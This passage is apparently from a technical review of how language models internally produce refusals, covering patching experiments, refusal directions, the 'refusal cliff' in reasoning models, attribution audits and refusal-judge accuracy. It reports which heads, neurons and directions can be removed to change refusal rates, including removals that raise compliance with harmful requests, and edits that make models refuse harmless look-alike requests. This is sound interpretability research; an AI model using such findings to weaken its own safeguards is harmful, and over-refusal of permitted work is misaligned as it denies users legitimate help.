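In the first three models, patching in attention outputs from harmful requests caused extra refusals, and restoring the later MLPs removed most of them. This is much better evidence than the scores alone, because it concerns whole replies and doesn't depend on a list of words. The patch had no effect on behavior in Qwen3.5-9B and almost none in the three models tested with reasoning switched on, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models.

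Two controls help interpret the cancellation. First, Weng and colleagues chose layers using half of the prompt pairs and tested them on the other half, this time measuring the refusal evidence score. Restoring the MLP outputs removed 27% of the patch's effect in Llama, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma. Second, they restored the attention outputs of the same layers, which removed at most 19% of the effect and made it larger in two models. So the MLPs matter more than attention at that depth.

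Which MLP layers are restored matters less. In a separate comparison in Gemma, restoring the selected MLPs removed 82% of the harmful patch's effect, while restoring randomly chosen later MLPs removed 74%. The gap was wider in Qwen3-8B, where the selected MLPs removed 65% and the random ones 30%.

In the test on held-out pairs, the restored layers were 22–23 of 32 in Llama, 20–23 of 36 in Qwen and 32–35 of 48 in Gemma, counting from zero. All of these come before the last quarter of the network, where the word-based score places most of the refusal writing. An MLP at layer 22 could affect the first word by writing a vector that doesn't align with any refusal token's row, which a later MLP then turns into "I". The early head in the toy example of direct logit attribution works this way. The experiment shows that a large part of the causal path runs through layers to which the score attributes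 less of the refusal writing. It doesn't show that the final layers are unimportant, because it wasn't designed to compare them with the earlier ones.

### Features that feed the refusal direction

Patching whole attention outputs shows that they contain something that can cause refusals, but not what it is. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short exploratory study of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, used gradients to try to identify it.

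The researchers started from the refusal direction $r$ at layer 15 and the last template token. For a given prompt, they calculated how a small change to the layer 5 hidden state at each token $t$ would change the model's position along $r$. They compared that gradient with the output direction $d_i$ of each sparse autoencoder feature and added up the results over the prompt:

$$g_t=\frac{\partial\,(r\cdot h_{15,\text{last}})}{\partial h_{5,t}},\qquad \text{score}_i=\sum_t g_t\cdot d_i.$$

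A feature with a high score is one whose increase would push the model toward refusing this prompt. No refusal word enters the calculation.

They applied this to three harmless requests that could sound suspicious but that the model answered. For a request to develop a strategy for hugging someone, the top features represented sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The features with the most negative scores for that request represented greetings, farewells and social gestures, which would make it seem more innocent. For a question about a laboratory experiment on bacteria, the top features included death and infectious disease. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, they included danger, scams and concealment.

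Adding one of the top features to the hidden states of the request, but not the reply, made the model refuse. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal direction. The refusals also matched the added feature. Adding the scam feature made the model decline to help with scamming, while adding the refusal direction itself produced a more general refusal. The words these features promote most, where reported, include "domination", "scam" and "fake", so a search for features that promote "Sorry" would not have found them.

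The matching explanations are weaker evidence than they look because, as one reader of the study commented, a model may begin a refusal and only then produce a justification for it. Adding a scam feature would probably make the model mention scams anyway. The gradients and the refusals themselves are better evidence that these features can cause a refusal.

It is less clear whether these features cause ordinary refusals. The researchers wrote the three prompts to be borderline, chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and added features that may have been nearly inactive in the original runs. They suspect the method would work less well on requests the model already refuses, because the signal along the refusal direction may already be saturated. At most, the study shows that raising the apparent harm of a borderline request at layer 5 is enough to trigger a refusal.

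### Tracing refusal across layers and positions

The gradient study summed its scores over all the prompt tokens, so its results don't show where in the request the signal arises. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the signal by token position and layer.

In one study, researchers wrote pairs of requests that differ in one key term, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They saved the hidden states from the harmful request, inserted them into the run on the harmless one at one token position and three neighboring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused. They examined one pair closely in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then combined the results for 40 pairs, aligned at the term that differs.

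Patching tokens before the differing word did nothing, because the two runs are identical up to that point. Patching the word itself caused refusals even in early layers, as expected, since this amounts to replacing "cake" with "bomb". Patching the tokens just after the word was more informative. It had almost no effect in early layers but caused the most refusals in the middle ones. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token before the reply. The most effective layers were deeper for tokens farther from the harmful word.

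Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its decision to refuse just after the harmful word. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the hidden state after "bomb" may encode the topic of the request, which later layers and tokens then use to produce a refusal. Patching would then move the topic rather than a decision. In this example, the token after "bomb" is the question mark that ends the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness rather than refusal at that position.

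The effect may be weaker at the last token partly because a state inserted there can influence only the reply, and not just because that position holds less information. A state inserted early in the prompt can influence every later token, including the template tokens where refusal may form.

The first-word score was misleading at some positions in the experiment. Hu and colleagues measured the loss on "I'm sorry" and also checked for full refusals. At these positions, the loss was low but the model didn't refuse, because patching had transferred only the first word of the refusal, "I'm", and the model continued with "happy".

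They describe their evidence as showing sufficiency, meaning that inserting a state can cause a refusal. They didn't remove the state from harmful requests to see whether the model still refuses, and they didn't identify the heads or MLPs involved.

They also trained a detector of harmful requests on hidden states from the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a version that took the strongest signal at any position flagged every example of one kind of disguised request, while a version that averaged over positions flagged none. The signal is evidently concentrated in a few tokens. Its exact pattern may matter less, since a version that examined each layer and position separately did about as well on most tests.

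### Reasoning models and the refusal cliff

Reasoning models generate hundreds or thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. Two studies measured how refusal changes over that span and found curves with opposite shapes.

In the six Qwen models mentioned earlier, Weng and colleagues found little direct contribution to refusal words during the reasoning. Just before the first token of the answer, the MLPs' total contribution to those words jumped to a median of 16.76. Harmful requests remained distinguishable from harmless ones throughout, though less clearly in the middle.

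The jump doesn't depend on the reasoning or the word list. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the median at the same point was still 13.94. With four word lists in two models, the total at the start of the answer always exceeded the highest value during reasoning, by 10.0 to 26.5.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) measured refusal with a probe instead of output words. They trained the probe on last-layer hidden states at the final token of 256 examples, to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies, then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that often answer harmful requests, such as smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted probability of refusal rose early and stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which close the reasoning section.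 They call this drop the refusal cliff. Models with better safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff, and their predicted probability of refusal sometimes rose at the end.

| | Weng and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Support for refusal words that MLPs add, on harmful minus harmless requests | A probe's predicted probability of refusal |
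| During reasoning | Low | High |
| At the start of the answer | Jumps | Drops sharply in poorly aligned models, little or not at all in others |

The end points are compatible because the models differ. Weng and colleagues studied Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, while the cliff appears in models that go on to answer harmful requests. A model about to answer shouldn't produce much support for "Sorry".

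The difference during reasoning comes from the measures, because the next token at that stage is almost never the start of a refusal. A score based on refusal words would therefore be low even if the refusal were already determined, so the low values don't show that the decision comes at the end.

The probe's high values are just as hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues read them as the model's intention to refuse. But they took their examples of refusal from a set of harmful requests and their examples of ordinary replies from a set of general conversations, so the probe could succeed by detecting harmful subject matter. The probe stayed high during reasoning while the word-based score stayed low, so it wasn't responding only to upcoming refusal words. The high plateau may mean only that the model is still processing something harmful. Testing the probe on harmful requests that the model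 answers and harmless ones that it refuses, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help to distinguish an intention to refuse from the detection of harmful content.

An intervention gives better evidence about the drop itself. Yin and colleagues scored each attention head by how much its output at the cliff raised or lowered the probe's refusal score. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it. Removing them raised the score and brought harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models. Cutting the reasoning short also made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. These results suggest that, whatever the plateau represents, attention carries something from the reasoning into the last few tokens, and that this makes refusal less likely.

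### Directions the unembedding barely reads

Several of the signals above influence refusals without directly raising the logits of refusal words. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and a researcher tracks 26 refusal tokens. Ignoring normalization, a vector can change in at least 4,070 dimensions without directly affecting any of the 26 logits. Later layers have their own weights and can respond to changes in any of those dimensions.

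A vector that misses the refusal tokens may still change the logits of other words. Some vectors hardly change any logit at all. To find them, write the unembedding as a sum over perpendicular input directions $q_i$:

$$W_U=\sum_i \sigma_i\,p_i\,q_i^{\top},$$

where the vectors $p_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Adding an amount $\alpha$ along $q_i$ changes the full list of logits by a vector of length $\alpha\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_i$ is small, even a large change along $q_i$ is nearly invisible to the logit lens.

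In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest $\sigma_i$ in the base versions of Llama 2 and called signals there "dark". Removing these directions after some early layers made the model's predictions much worse, so the model does use them. Removing other directions while keeping the dark ones did less damage. When Cancedda removed a quarter of the directions this way after layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the average loss per token rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

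The model uses this space mainly to handle excess attention, though Cancedda had suspected that it might store long-range information there without disturbing the next word. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention even when it has nothing useful to copy, so the model directs the excess to the first token of the text. That token's hidden state holds a large dark vector that early MLPs write and late layers erase. When Cancedda swapped dark signals between texts at every token except the first, the damage largely disappeared.

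This shows that a signal can be essential to the model even if it has little direct effect on the logits. It isn't evidence that such signals carry safety information. Cancedda didn't study chat models or refusals, and the most important dark signal is the same for every prompt, so it can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gives an example where the hidden information does depend on the prompt. Language models are often bad at counting the items in a passage. Probes trained on the hidden states of models from three families nevertheless recovered the right count almost perfectly, with $R^2$ above 0.99 (1 is perfect prediction). Yet when Qwen3-8B had to choose among the nine digits, it picked the right one only 13.7% of the time. The directions that encode the count had cosine similarities of at most 0.032 with the unembedding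 rows for digits.

That figure is unsurprising, because two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with an absolute value of about 0.016 or less. We would expect near-orthogonality unless training had specifically aligned the directions. Garcia also finds the values indistinguishable from random.

Garcia then tried two repairs. Retraining only the nine digit rows raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% when the model wrote freely. A small change to the attention weights raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1% and moved the correct digit's median rank in the logit lens at the last layer from about 55,000th to first.

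After the second repair, the count direction at layer 2 was still nearly orthogonal to the digit rows, with an average absolute cosine of 0.007. The early representation was as unreadable as before, but the model could now count because later layers had learned to turn that representation into a digit. Garcia's explanation, that counting fails because the count lies in the wrong direction, is therefore incomplete. When the count direction is orthogonal in an early layer, the model can still succeed if later layers convert the information.

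The probes also read the hidden states at the counted words, while the output depends on the last token. Attention has to move the count to the last token, which may be why changing attention helped most. Similarly, attention has to move harm information from the instruction token to the last token before the model can use it to produce "I cannot". Nadaf's function vectors, which steer tasks without decoding to the right answers, are consistent with this.

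### Reading a state through later layers

If later layers convert an unreadable signal into words, a readout could try to include those layers' effect. The Jacobian lens does this by multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$, the average effect of small changes at layer $\ell$ on the final hidden states. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity. The row for "Sorry" in $W_UJ_\ell$ can therefore serve as a token direction for layer $\ell$ that accounts for the average response of later layers.

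*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced the method, compared a chat model with its base model. It found that post-training made words related to safety concerns appear in the readout while the model was still processing the user's message. Like the work of Zhao and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, this result indicates that safety-relevant information exists before the reply begins.

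*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognize danger, describes the readout as content that the model could put into words later, not as its next token. So if "dangerous" appears while the model processes a request, the model won't necessarily refuse. It may instead answer with a warning or never mention danger.

Averaging is a particular problem for refusal because it makes the Jacobian lens underestimate a response that occurs only in unusual contexts. In the toy model from direct logit attribution, an MLP adds support for "Sorry" equal to three times the amount by which a harm signal exceeds 1, and adds none below that threshold. Its derivative is therefore 3 above the threshold and 0 below it. If harm exceeds the threshold in one-tenth of the texts used for averaging, the average derivative is 0.3. For a request with a harm signal of 2, the Jacobian lens then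 gives a logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" of 1.2, while the true difference is 6. The ordinary logit lens, applied before the MLP, gives 0. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text, where requests that a chat model would refuse are probably rare.

Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts noisy in the early layers, about the first third of the network, which include much of the region where Weng and colleagues found that harm becomes readable. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the R-Lens, the variant described earlier, finds directions for intermediate steps of a computation that have larger causal effects than those the Jacobian lens finds. But *U-Space* compared the two lenses on measuring a model's uncertainty and found the R-Lens no better in early layers. Neither result directly concerns refusal.

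The method may also fail on some models. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found readouts full of commas, spaces and other common tokens. After the researchers filtered out small values, the lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all prompts. They traced these tokens to a few coordinates of GPT-2's hidden states that are always extremely large.

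Such coordinates also undermine one argument for why the lens should work. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), earlier work justified the average Jacobian as approximately the best linear map from a hidden state to the model's output. That argument assumes that hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, but in real transformers a few values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

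## Testing whether a token-based explanation is causal

The claim "these components produce refusal" can mean several things, and intervening on the components can support one of them without showing whether the others are true.

### Sufficiency, specificity and necessity

A set of components is sufficient for refusal if changing that set alone makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. The effect is specific to that set if the same change to a comparable set, such as random components from the same layers, doesn't cause refusals. A set is necessary if the model stops refusing without it.

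A set of components can be sufficient to change a model's behavior without being necessary. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0. On one request the score is −4, because ten components each lower it by 1 and others raise it by a total of 6. Turning off any five of the ten brings the score to 1, and the model refuses. Turning off the first five is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because turning off the last five works equally well. The effect is still specific, since turning off five unrelated components would leave the score at −4.

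### What each test rules out

| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Compare refusal words with matched control vocabularies | The component writes more strongly toward all words |
| Change random components in the same layers | Any change of that size at that depth has the same effect |
| Patch the component and let later layers respond | Later layers cancel what the component writes |
| Have a judge read the complete replies | Only the opening words change |
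| Try new phrasings and new types of harm | The effect is limited to prompts like those used in the search |
| Count refusals of harmless requests | The model now refuses almost everything |

Weng and colleagues ran the first test, which measures only words, on attention as well as on MLPs. For attention, the ratio of refusal writing to control writing rose from 0.77 before post-training to 1.63 after it, a smaller rise than for MLPs.

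Patching can detect effects that a component's own score leaves out. In 21 model setups without reasoning, Weng and colleagues replaced one attention layer's output on a harmless request with its output on a matched harmful one. The final refusal evidence score generally rose, most visibly for middle and later layers, but the contribution of the same layer's MLP to refusal words barely changed, so measuring only that contribution would have missed most of the effect.

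The last test matters because it is easy to make a model refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompts, including harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. Before steering, Gemma 2 9B refused 50% of the requests it should refuse and 50% of the harmless ones, by design. Steering along any of the directions raised these rates to at least 92% and 93%, respectively. Each direction was therefore sufficient to cause refusal without making the model more selective.

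### Fifty neurons and a refusal template

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found neurons in Qwen3-4B that passed almost every test but failed when someone read the model's replies. They measured the average logit of some refusal tokens minus the average logit of some affirmative ones. In ordinary runs of three model families, the sign of this gap matched the model's behavior on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts. They ranked Qwen3-4B's 350,208 MLP neurons by how much each contributed to changes in the gap when they slightly altered the prompt, and kept the top 50.

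Removing these 50 neurons cut the gap by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones accounted for 89.5% of the gap, and the model refused all six harmless prompts tested. These results suggest that the neurons are sufficient, specific and largely necessary.

The neurons were necessary for the token gap but not for refusal. Removing them changed the format of about 80% of the replies to 520 harmful prompts. In 296 cases, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses. The token gap predicted behavior well in the intact model but poorly after the intervention, so checking a score on ordinary runs isn't enough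 to show that an explanation is causal.

The result also depends on how the researchers count compliance. In a separate test of the same 50 neurons, Liu and colleagues report that 12 of 14 refused prompts switched to compliance, based on replies of up to 60 tokens. That is hard to reconcile with 3 out of 520 unless the two tests define compliance differently. One test may have counted a reply as compliance if it warned of harm but lacked a stock refusal, while the other did not.

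Another search might also select different neurons. When Liu and colleagues scored an entirely different refusal token, only 30% of the selected neurons stayed the same. A search using prompts about suicide shared 66% of its neurons with the general set, but its top 500 didn't include the general set's most important neuron.

### The "Faithfulness to Refusal" audit

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested whether common ways of ranking a model's parts identify the parts that matter causally. They ranked what they call neuron rows, which are rows of the weight matrices inside attention layers and MLPs, not rows of the unembedding matrix. Each row produces one number in its matrix's output, and setting the row to zero silences that number without retraining.

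The first half of the audit used ordinary text. In five base models, Eswar and colleagues removed the rows that each of seven methods ranked least important, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B had a perplexity of about 11. Removing 30% of its rows raised this to 66 with a ranking that combined two attribution methods, and to about 140,000 with a ranking by average activation. Yet the activation ranking was more reproducible, which shows that a reproducible ranking can still be wrong. The rank correlation between 8 and 128 text samples was 0.994 for the activation ranking and 0.945 for the combined ranking.

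In the second half, Eswar and colleagues studied refusal in four chat models and five areas of harm. They measured a margin at the last token of the prompt, defined as the average logit of refusal tokens minus that of compliance tokens. The refusal tokens were the first tokens of up to 40 refusal openings, such as "Unfortunately", and the compliance tokens were the first tokens of up to 40 compliant openings, such as "Sure". Elsewhere, the paper defines the margin with the highest logit in each group instead of the average. They estimated each row's influence on the margin with two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG), using 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then zeroed a small share of the rows, chosen to raise refusals of harmful requests while keeping ordinary text fluent.

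LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate rose to between 82% and 95% on requests involving hate or crime, but was at most 8% on matched harmless requests. To test specificity, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer, using three random selections for each area.

| Area of harm | Share of rows zeroed | Refusal rate, rows chosen by LRP | Refusal rate, random rows | Difference |
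|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.540 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.662 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.455 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.765 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.555 |

The choice of rows clearly matters, not only the choice of layers. But the differences overstate how much refusals rose. The intact model already refused 0.488 of the hate requests, so zeroing the chosen rows raised refusals by about 0.33. The rest of the 0.540 difference comes from zeroing random rows, which made the model refuse less.

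The largest difference, for medical requests, is among the least informative. Zeroing the chosen 10% of rows left the model unable to solve any problems in a standard math test. Zeroing a random 10% probably does at least as much damage, and a badly damaged model may fail to refuse because it can't write a coherent refusal. The results with 1% or 2% of rows are better evidence.

Eswar and colleagues also report the best of 36 settings for each combination of model, method and area. This favors the chosen rows, since the random rows reused the settings that worked best for LRP. Nearby settings gave refusal rates within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best, so this can't explain the whole difference. They ran the random-row control only for LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

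### What the extra refusals cost

An over-refusal test needs to include harmless requests that look harmful, because edits that seem selective on other harmless requests can still make the model refuse many of these. After the edits, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, the attribution-based edits raised the refusal rate from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. With the LRP edit for hate, the model refused 0.4% of the matched harmless requests but 78% of those in OR-Bench-Hard.

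The edits also damaged reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the intact model got 51% right. The edits for hate and crime lowered this by 22 to 34 percentage points.

The audit's main weakness is the small classifier, made by the security company ProtectAI, that labels each complete reply as a refusal or not. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists a refusal classifier from the same company among convenient tools that may miss refusal patterns specific to an application. A more serious problem, which Eswar and colleagues acknowledge, is that their margin and their classifier both respond to stock refusal openings. A model that had learned only to begin its replies like refusals would pass both.

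They consider this unlikely because the edits also raised refusals on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 450 questions in 45 categories, to between 76% and 98% for hate and crime. This result doesn't address the objection, because the same classifier scored those replies and new questions can't reveal its bias toward certain phrases. The test of new harm types also appears narrower than the 45 categories suggest. The unedited LLaMA-3.2-1B has a SORRY-Bench refusal rate of about 54% for hate and 20% for medical, which implies that the researchers tested each edit on questions from its own area. They note that the decisive check would be to use a judge that recognizes many forms of refusal.

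### Why two sets of rows can both work

LRP and IG mostly selected different rows. For their lists of the top 1% of rows, the Jaccard index (the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on either) was 3% to 6% in all four models and all five areas, so each list shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. The index between LRP and a random selection was about 0.5%.

Zeroing either set of rows raised refusals, even though the two sets mostly differ. For hate requests in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the refusal rate rose to 82% with LRP and 84% with IG. Each set is therefore sufficient to raise refusals, but neither is the sole refusal mechanism. Eswar and colleagues say that they did not test necessity, and conclude that refusal occupies a "redundant subspace" in which many sets of rows would work.

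The evidence can be explained without backups, although the word "redundant" suggests them. In the example with ten components, two separate sets of five were each sufficient because the components' effects added up. The two sets of rows may also influence the same later computation. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40% of IG's top rows for hate are in the first third of the network, while 44% of LRP's are in the last third, so the early rows could act partly through the late ones.

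The audit also increased refusals on requests the model often answered. This shows that the rows can affect refusal, but not that they cause the intact model's refusals.

### Evidence for backups

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that several directions can each be sufficient to increase refusal without serving as backups for one another. A comparison training method produced five directions that could each make the model refuse noticeably more, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 97% as the researchers removed directions one by one. In a model trained to have redundant refusal directions, compliance rose only to 1% after they removed all ten. Whether a model has backups may therefore depend on how developers train it.

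In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for backups in two ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for sparse autoencoder features that refusals depend on, and judged the replies with a classifier for harmful content instead of a list of phrases. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features found were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. Leaving these inactive features out of the intervention greatly weakened its effect. They conclude that the features switch on when others are missing, much as later layers can compensate for a missing attention head.

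Two further results support a role for these features in refusal. Removing the same number of random active features changed the outcome on no prompts in Llama and only five in Gemma. When the researchers activated the dormant features on a harmless question about meditation, Gemma called meditation harmful and, at higher activation values, refused to answer, while Llama only repeated "no".

The evidence for backups in Llama is weaker than it looks. After the intervention, 74% of the dormant features became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the first token of the text. The request comes later, so these features weren't responding to harm in it. Their activation may be a side effect of the intervention. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens, which is more consistent with a backup. The search also kept features based on the probability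 of "I", so some may affect only the wording of the response.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives a reason not to count every direction as a separate mechanism. Its 11 directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and removing one usually left most refusals of other types in place. But combinations of autoencoder features, some shared by many types of refusal, could closely reconstruct each direction. Refusal probably has several partly overlapping routes, but it is unclear how well one can replace another.

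### How reliable refusal judges are

Several of these tests depend on a judge, and judges make mistakes. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compares seven automated methods on 2,250 replies that people had labeled. The best method agreed with the human label 95.1% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 97.9% of the time.

Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

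$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The best method's kappa was 0.901, which corresponds to chance agreement of about 50%.

Keyword matching can do much worse. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 human-labeled replies to requests about biological hazards. Of the replies it marked as refusals, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the set. A trained judge from SORRY-Bench classified 90.0% of the replies correctly.

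A judge that works well in one language may not in another. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers reviewed 320 of the judge's labels in each of several Indian languages. Their agreement with the judge (kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in most languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. An average over many prompts can hide a few that the judge repeatedly mislabels.

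Some disagreements between automated judges and people reflect unclear cases more than poor judges. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a panel of three automated judges matched the majority of three people on 45 of 50 replies. The panel labeled the other five replies refusals, and one of the three people agreed with it each time.

Others come from definitions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* counts a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal, while *Which Words a Model Fears* requires an explicit statement that the assistant can't or won't help, and counts the reply as a refusal even if the requested content follows. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* has a separate label, "ambiguous", for replies that only ask for missing information. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes the emerging practice as using judges from several companies, requiring a consensus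 such as three out of five, and reporting how often they agree. This reduces the influence of any one judge's habits, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a refusal.

Judge errors do less harm when they stay constant. Suppose a judge recognizes a share $s$ of refusals and wrongly labels a share $f$ of other replies as refusals. If the true refusal rate falls by $\Delta$, the measured rate falls by

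$$(s-f)\,\Delta.$$

For the best method in *Which Words a Model Fears*, $s$ is 0.959 and $f$ is 0.058, so a true fall of 10 points is measured as about 9. For keyword matching in the test by Quan and colleagues, $s$ is 0.564 and $f$ is about 0.038, so the same fall is measured as about 5. The formula assumes that $s$ and $f$ stay constant, but an intervention that alters a model's wording changes $s$ for any method that relies on wording.

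### A worked diagnosis

Suppose direct logit attribution gives an attention head a high score for "Sorry". A researcher removes the head and collects replies to 200 harmful requests.

| | Head intact | Head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals found by keywords | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) | −30 points |
| Refusals found by a judge | 190 (95%) | 180 (90%) | −5 points |

If the judge is as accurate as the best method above, the true fall is about 5.5 points. If keyword matching had constant error rates like those Quan and colleagues found, it would then show a fall of about 3 points, not 30. So removing the head must have changed the wording of the refusals. If every keyword match is a real refusal, refusals without a stock phrase rose from 10 to 60.

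These results support the claim that the head helps produce the usual refusal phrases, but not that it makes the model refuse, because the model still refuses 180 of the 200 requests without it. The head may still contribute to the decision, since the 5-point fall may be real and later layers may have compensated for the missing head.

The fall could also be noise, and judging that requires counting how many replies changed in each direction. If ten refusals became answers and no answers became refusals, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. If twenty refusals became answers and ten answers became refusals, the net fall would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

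The next test is to remove random heads from the same layer, one at a time, and have the same judge read the complete replies to the same 200 requests. If judged refusals typically fall by about 5 points, the original head has no special effect on whether the model refuses. If they hardly change, the original head probably has a small effect of its own.

To test whether an attention head that promotes "Sorry" contributes to refusal beyond that first word, the researcher should patch the head's output from harmful requests into runs on matched harmless ones. Beginning a reply with "Sorry" can itself lead to a refusal, so the researcher should compare the patched runs with harmless runs in which the reply is only forced to begin with that word. If patching causes more replies to be judged refusals than the forced opening does, the head contributes something more.
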